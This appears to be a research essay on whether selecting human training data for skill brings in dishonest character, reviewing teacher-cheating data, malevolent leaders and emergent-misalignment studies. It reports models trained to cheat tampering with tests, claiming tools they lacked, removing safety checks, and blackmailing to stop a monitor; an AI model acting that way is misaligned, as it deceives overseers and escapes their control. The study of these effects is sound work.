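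The study contains a small finding in favor of able people. Schools whose teachers had attended more prestigious colleges had less cheating. When average college quality was one standard deviation higher, the cheating rate was about 0.2 percentage points lower, compared with an average rate of 1.1%. This compares schools rather than individual teachers, and schools that attract such teachers may differ in other ways that Jacob and Levitt's adjustments missed.

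### Does success attract bad people or change them?

If successful people behave worse than others, it may be because dishonest people are more likely to succeed, because success makes people worse, or because success gives them opportunities that they would always have taken, as Barnett argued about taking control of humanity. The high rate of psychopathy in companies fits the first two explanations equally well, since each study measured people only once.

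To learn whether power corrupts people or they were untrustworthy to begin with, researchers must measure the same people before and after they gain power, or assign power at random. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, cite studies suggesting that power corrupts, and accept that most people who rise to the top of an autocratic regime may become more malevolent along the way.

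In the Chicago data, cheating varied with circumstances. From 1996, schools with too few students reaching the national norm in reading could face closure, and weak students in some grades had to repeat the year. In a class one standard deviation below average, the threat of closure raised the rate of cheating on a test by 0.43 percentage points and the rule on repeating a year raised it by about 0.65, compared with an average rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, where the policies posed little threat, showed no significant change. Cheating was also about 50% more common where teachers gave the test to their own students. Jacob and Levitt couldn't follow individual teachers, so staff changes may explain part of the rise, but the pattern fits ordinary people responding to pressure.

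How much a developer can fix by filtering the data depends on which explanation is right. If dishonest people are more likely to succeed, removing them from the data fixes most of the problem. If power changes people, removing the worst ones does little, because the remaining records also show how people behaved after gaining power, and the imitator learns that people in such positions act this way. If success only gives people more opportunities to misbehave, the records of junior staff look clean, but an imitator trained on them may misbehave once it has a senior person's powers.

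### When a few people could do most of the harm

A group's average trustworthiness can hide the people who matter most. Althaus and Baumann argue that humanity's long-term future depends to an important extent on keeping malevolent people out of power. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of the dark triad traits or of sadism (enjoying others' pain). They cite Hitler, Mao and Stalin, who caused several of history's worst atrocities. They also argue that malevolent people seek power more than others and may be better at getting it. With advanced AI, such a person might gain permanent control of the world.

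A weak tendency could still matter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1% of leaders are malevolent and each is 100 times as likely as an ordinary leader to cause a catastrophe. Malevolent leaders then cause about half of all catastrophes. If competition for power doubles their share to 2%, catastrophes become about 50% more common, and if it raises their share to 10%, catastrophes become more than five times as common. So Landay and colleagues can be right that the average link between psychopathy and leadership is weak, and Althaus and Baumann can also be right that it is dangerous.

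The weakest part of the case is the evidence that personality caused the atrocities. A list of history's worst dictators leaves out malevolent leaders who did little damage. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm, and that political instability and extremist ideologies may have mattered more. They reply that leaders who shared an ideology behaved very differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev were Marxist-Leninists like Stalin but caused far less harm. Malevolent people are also more likely to adopt violent ideologies. This supports some role for personality, though Khrushchev and Gorbachev also governed a different country from the one Stalin took over.

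Althaus and Baumann also compare ways of choosing leaders. If a country filled its offices by lot, its leaders would be as likely to be malevolent as everyone else. Fierce competition might produce worse leaders than a lottery, and careful selection might produce better ones. An exact imitator works like the lottery, while a filtered one works like the competition, with the developer's score determining what wins.

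Their proposals include screening the people whose feedback trains advanced AI systems and the first people whose brains are copied into a computer. Such a copy would be the extreme case of imitation, with only one person to imitate. They add that even if the first copies were all decent, competition among copies could later lead to malevolent ones.

Later work has mostly developed this case rather than tested it. Buhler (2023) examines how a malevolent person's influence could leave an advanced AI with preferences that make a catastrophe more likely. Posts listed under the EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* discuss how to define and measure malevolence. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, rates the problem in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors* as possibly among the best to work on, but with fewer known opportunities than its top priorities.

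### Filtering on conduct as well as skill

If results are honest, filtering on skill changes character only a little, and possibly for the better, so the most useful step is to verify the results. This takes less work after filtering. A developer who keeps the best ten of 1,000 reports has to check the sources of only those ten, and removing the fabricated one leaves nine excellent honest reports. The Chicago retest worked the same way, since the schools retested only about 100 classrooms.

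A developer could also score people's conduct, using complaints, audits or colleagues' opinions. Suppose skill correlates at −0.1 with trustworthiness, and the conduct score correlates at +0.3 with trustworthiness and is otherwise unrelated to skill. Keeping the top 1% by skill raises the share of very untrustworthy people from 0.13% to 0.30%. Then keeping only the half with the better conduct scores lowers it to about 0.10%, below the original level. Discarding only the worst 5% on conduct instead lowers it just to 0.25%, because a weak score leaves many untrustworthy people in the middle of the ranking.

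Filtering on conduct by keeping half of the top 1% raises the ratio cap from 100 to 200. Any harmful behavior that neither score detects, and that goes with a good impression, may then become twice as common as it was before the filter.

Wrongly flagging someone as a psychopath does less harm when choosing training data than when choosing leaders. Suppose a test detects 90% of psychopaths and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 1.2% of people are psychopaths, only 18% of the people it flags are psychopaths. If 12.9% are, the figure rises to 73%. Althaus and Baumann worry that such tests would treat people unfairly and that governments might use them to discredit opponents. A developer who wrongly discards someone's work records loses some data but does that person little harm, so even an inaccurate test may be worth using.

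The more serious difficulty is that the most dangerous people may pass screening. Althaus and Baumann expect them to have the intelligence and self-control to hide that they are dangerous, and point out that Chamberlain trusted Hitler and that Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Questionnaire answers are easy to fake, and a charming person can fool colleagues too. Althaus and Baumann hope that brain scans might one day be harder to fake, though this would need a lot of scientific progress.

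Suppose 1% of candidates are dishonest but behave perfectly whenever anyone might notice. They all have spotless records, and so do 90% of the others. Keeping only people with spotless records then raises the dishonest share from 1% to 1.1%. The filter removes careless and impulsive people, who are easier to catch anyway.

A better test would be how people act when the stakes are high and nobody is watching, but such occasions are rare and seldom leave a record. Suppose one clerk in 1,000 would steal when a large sum was within easy reach. If the records cover 50 such occasions, each with a different clerk, there is a 95% chance that they show no theft. The same records may contain a million small payments that every clerk handled honestly. A developer can fit a model closely to the small payments and still have almost no evidence about how clerks handle large sums.

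## What happens when a language model is trained on rare human behavior?

Records of people handling small payments honestly don't determine what a model trained on them will do when it could take a large sum. Filtering the training data has the same problem. Training on the ten best reports shows a model how their authors write reports, but customers will also ask it about medicine, money and revenge. Its answers to those questions depend on whether training changed only its report writing or also the kind of person it imitates.

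### What an imitator of many people might learn

A system trained on one person's writing might learn to roughly copy that person. It is much less clear what a system learns from the writing of millions. It might learn many separate models, one for each writer or subculture, and use the prompt to pick which one to run. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, would then mostly change how often each model runs. Choosing only excellent reports for fine-tuning would make the system more often imitate the people who write such reports, including their other habits.

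Alternatively, the system might learn one general model of people with adjustable traits. It would estimate what the writer knows, believes and feels, and predict what such a person would write. It could imitate combinations of traits that nobody in the data has, such as a Buddhist monk who trades derivatives. The traits might also switch abilities on or off, so that the system never writes with more skill than the person it imitates. Or the system might hold everyone's combined knowledge in a single store, with the traits determining only how much of it appears in the text. In that case, fine-tuning could set the traits to "knows everything and plans extremely well", and the result might outdo every demonstrator.

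These are speculations, and a real network may do a bit of each. If the network contains separate models of different writers, training filters them, and unrelated traits come along about as often as they accompany the trained behavior in real writers. If it has adjustable traits, training changes whichever ones most easily account for the examples, and may combine traits that rarely occur together in people. If it only learns a new habit for one task, its behavior elsewhere wouldn't change.

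A made-up case shows how examples on one narrow topic could be strong evidence about a writer's character. Suppose 1% of writers are malicious and always give bad advice about cars, 5% know little about cars and give bad advice half the time, and everyone else gives bad advice 1% of the time. After one piece of bad advice, the probability that the writer is malicious is about 23%. After ten in a row, it is over 99%, because an ignorant writer would have got about half of them right. A malicious writer would also give bad medical advice, so a model that drew this inference would give dangerous medical advice after training only on bad advice about cars.

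### The insecure-code experiments

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect of this kind, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, describes the original experiment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

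Betley and colleagues also trained control models. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code with a harmless educational purpose. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change. The model seems to pick up the character of someone who gives a stranger dangerous code without a warning.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked the copies 44 questions from Betley and colleagues. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

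Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and training on the correct sets did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each of its own answers, with no bad answers to copy, yet it became misaligned in many of the tested fields. Because a score carries very little information, they conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it. The trained model's written reasoning occasionally named its role, such as a "bad boy persona".

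### Character traits inside the model

Wang and colleagues found that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after the harmful training, and strengthened or weakened the ones that had changed most. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or fan fiction.

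Their explanation resembles the model with adjustable traits. Pretraining teaches the model many characters, including bad ones. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so strengthening the villain is an easy way to fit training examples of such advice. But a stronger villain also affects the model's answers about other subjects, such as banks, spouses and governments.

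The villains appear to come largely from stories. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and strengthening single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories of villainous characters and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant directions can be found in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so the "persona" is less likely to be just a name for the damage that fine-tuning does.

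Other results fit the villain explanation less well. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological ones. Another team had reported 4.0% after training on openly misaligned code. Unusual taste in art is poor evidence of wanting to hurt anyone, so part of the effect may come from any unusual fine-tuning, which could weaken earlier safety training.

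A model that has moved toward a harmful character is also different from one that has become worse at keeping characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes distinguishing the two by running the harmful training while forcing the model to keep its old answers whenever it plays other characters. If the assistant still turns malicious, the cause can't be that the model has become worse at keeping characters apart in general.

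### Which results held up

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate of misaligned answers, Betley and colleagues' 20%, came from eight questions selected because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, with two runs of each. They counted a model as affected only if insecure code made it worse than secure code did, since any fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Two models, both among the largest at over 200 billion parameters, met this test in both runs, and three more met it in one. In the affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so stopping early usually avoided most of the misalignment.

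The size limit seems to apply only to insecure code. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after other narrow training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect at that size, using risky financial advice, but saw no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly appears as harmful answers to innocent questions, so a developer who tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests could miss it.

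The measured rate of misaligned answers also depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate can make lost ability look like a change in character and hide which behaviors changed. Comparing a model with a control that had the same amount of training therefore gives better evidence than any one percentage. These comparisons support a real effect in at least some models, but they don't show that bad conduct in one area always spreads.

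### Training on high scorers, honest or not

Insecure code is a deliberately bad training set, whereas a developer who filters data wants good examples. The closest study to that case is *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted answers caused more. The highest-voted answers were written by people and had been voted the best, so this result counts against filtering. But both sets were also narrow, and the misalignment they share may come from narrow training rather than from bad character in the people who wrote the popular answers.

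Wang and colleagues got milder results from human examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten human-written sets, including one of 6,000 program functions that a model had judged to be the most insecure in a larger collection. Misaligned answers appeared together with incoherent ones, and models trained on the bad sets were only slightly more misaligned than those trained on the good ones. When they kept only the versions of the models that were still coherent, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1% for every set. This may be because human errors have many innocent causes, such as haste or ignorance, so a collection of them doesn't suggest one kind of person, whereas GPT-4o's wrong advice was always written to be wrong.

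A filtered set usually mixes honest work with some cheating. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. The toxic-persona feature became more active at only 5%, while the misalignment score was still zero. Keeping the ten best of the thousand reports produces a set with 10% fabrications, which is above the 5% that made the feature more active but below the 25% that produced misalignment with health answers. Where cheats make up about 55% of the top 1%, as in the example of cheating that raises scores, the set is well past the level that affected the health model. These thresholds come from invented advice, so they are only a rough guide.

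Reinforcement learning can also select cheating directly. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the way to pass was to cheat. The instructions hinted at ways to do this, such as ending the program before any test ran. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, almost all its attempts were cheating by the end. The researchers then put each model in situations where it could, for instance, blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise.

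When Jose and Stastny added a sentence to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, it still cheated but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never cheated. The control with insecure code for educational purposes gave a similar result. Training seems to carry over what an act implies about the person who does it, and cheating with permission doesn't imply bad character.

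However, Jose and Stastny cite another team that found no measurable benefit from such instructions. Jose and Stastny also tried, without success, to teach the lesson beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. Its answers then favored cheating, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models without this preparation. A model's stated opinion of an act therefore does not reliably predict what training on that act will do.

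Cheating doesn't always spread so widely. A version of o3-mini that learned to tamper with programming tests about 80% of the time scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' main test of misalignment. But it had become more likely to claim it had used tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that cheating a model picks up from examples grows during later reinforcement learning, even in weak models, and spreads to new kinds of task. A few examples of cheating that get past a filter may therefore have little effect until reinforcement learning begins.

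### Does good behavior spread too?

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, looked for the same effect in the other direction. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful but not safe, and more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained it on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half good responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed examples that overlapped with some other kinds of harm, such as misinformation, so they could test those separately.

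Every model gave fewer unsafe answers after training, and even the least successful narrow model's rate fell by about 56 percentage points. This isn't the exact reverse of emergent misalignment, because the test used harmful requests and a model could do well by refusing more often. To check for a more specific effect, Del Pinal and colleagues based each model's training examples on one of four sets of principles, including one focused on consequences and one on moral rules. They then asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. The model trained on consequence-based answers to a single kind of request agreed more with consequentialist statements and less with rule-based ones, which general caution wouldn't explain. The effects of a fourth set of principles, which told the model to defer to people, carried over less well.

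Training on good examples can also undo emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on fewer than 150 examples of correct health advice, after which only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. It still wrote insecure code more often than a copy they had retrained on secure code, so the health advice corrected its general character more than its habit of writing insecure code.

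Rao and colleagues advise caution about such quick fixes. In their first experiments, about 40 examples of safe financial advice restored good behavior, and later harmful training could no longer corrupt the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

### Asking for an extremely capable person

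Some developers will skip the training and ask a model to write as an extremely capable person. If the model has adjustable traits, the prompt sets them directly, and the other traits it brings out depend on whom the training text describes as extremely capable. Among real people, higher intelligence is associated with slightly less psychopathy, if the two are related at all, but fiction has many brilliant schemers.

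Suppose one in 1,000 highly capable real people would deceive a client, but one in 20 highly capable fictional characters would. A model that learned equally from both sources how such people behave would deceive clients about 2.5% of the time, about 25 times the real rate. This adds to the trade-off described in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, in which stronger selection leads to both more capable people and more dangerous characters.

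This risk is extrapolated from experiments that trained models on conduct and didn't ask them for ability. In those experiments, giving a harmless reason for insecure code changed what the model learned from it, so asking for a capable and scrupulous person may give better results than asking only for a capable one. That would depend on how many such people the training text contains, and on whether the model can write convincingly as one without being one, as a con artist does.

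### Too little variety

Ordinary chat models also depart from the human distribution in the opposite direction, by losing its rare answers. Researchers have begun to use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for each person in a sample.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) applies such a test to one survey item. Thirty people answered it on a numbered scale: 8 chose 1, 13 chose 2, 8 chose 3, and one chose 4, for a mean of 2.07 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Each of 31 models then answered 20 times for each person, given a description of that person. For 29 of the models, the average answers varied less from person to person than the people's real answers did, with a typical standard deviation of 0.55. The mean correlation between a model's average answer for a person and that person's real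 answer was only 0.05.

One model answered 2 in 552 of 560 tries. Its mean of 1.99 was close to the human mean, but its answers barely varied. The most common human answer was also 2. Yet if the 30 people are representative, a judge who knew how often the model and people gave each answer could correctly guess whether a single answer came from the model or a person about 78% of the time.

Other kinds of questions give similar results. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) had models judge short descriptions of people and situations, 200 times each, on topics such as fair wages and discrimination. Models tuned to follow instructions varied less than people did. Base models varied more but were a poor substitute because many of their answers were invalid.

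Spread is also hard to measure. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested whether a model could predict how much people's answers to new survey questions would vary. The model ranked the 12 questions that shared a five-point scale by variance no better than chance, with a rank correlation of 0.03. After an adjustment for how little answers can vary near the end of a scale, the correlation across 21 questions was 0.66. The previous year's responses still predicted the ranking of raw variances better than the model did.

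Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an obvious possible cause of the narrowing, because raters reward the answer they like best and never reward variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites evidence that this training makes a model's outputs less diverse than training on examples alone does. The paper doesn't claim to show that it narrowed the answers of the models it studied.

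*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites two studies in which fine-tuning on survey data brought models' predicted answers closer to those of human groups, as one would expect from imitation training.

### Where default models stand

Both a default chat model and one that has become misaligned easily count as human-bounded under the support reading, which includes any possible human behavior. A misaligned model may recommend robbing a bank, but people have written many characters who do the same. Only a stricter version, limited to what a decent adviser might tell a customer, would rule out that advice.

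If "human-bounded" means typical of people, the evidence is clearest for common behavior. Base models come close to people in ordinary dialogue, and chat models are measurably further away, partly because their answers cluster around the most common one. For rare behavior, there is almost no human data to compare models with. The misalignment experiments compare models with other models, not with people answering the same questions. If one person in 1,000 would seriously advise a stranger to commit a crime, a model that did so in 6% of its answers would do it 60 times as often as the public, but nobody has established the human figure. The survey studies do include people, but usually too few to show how common a rare view is.
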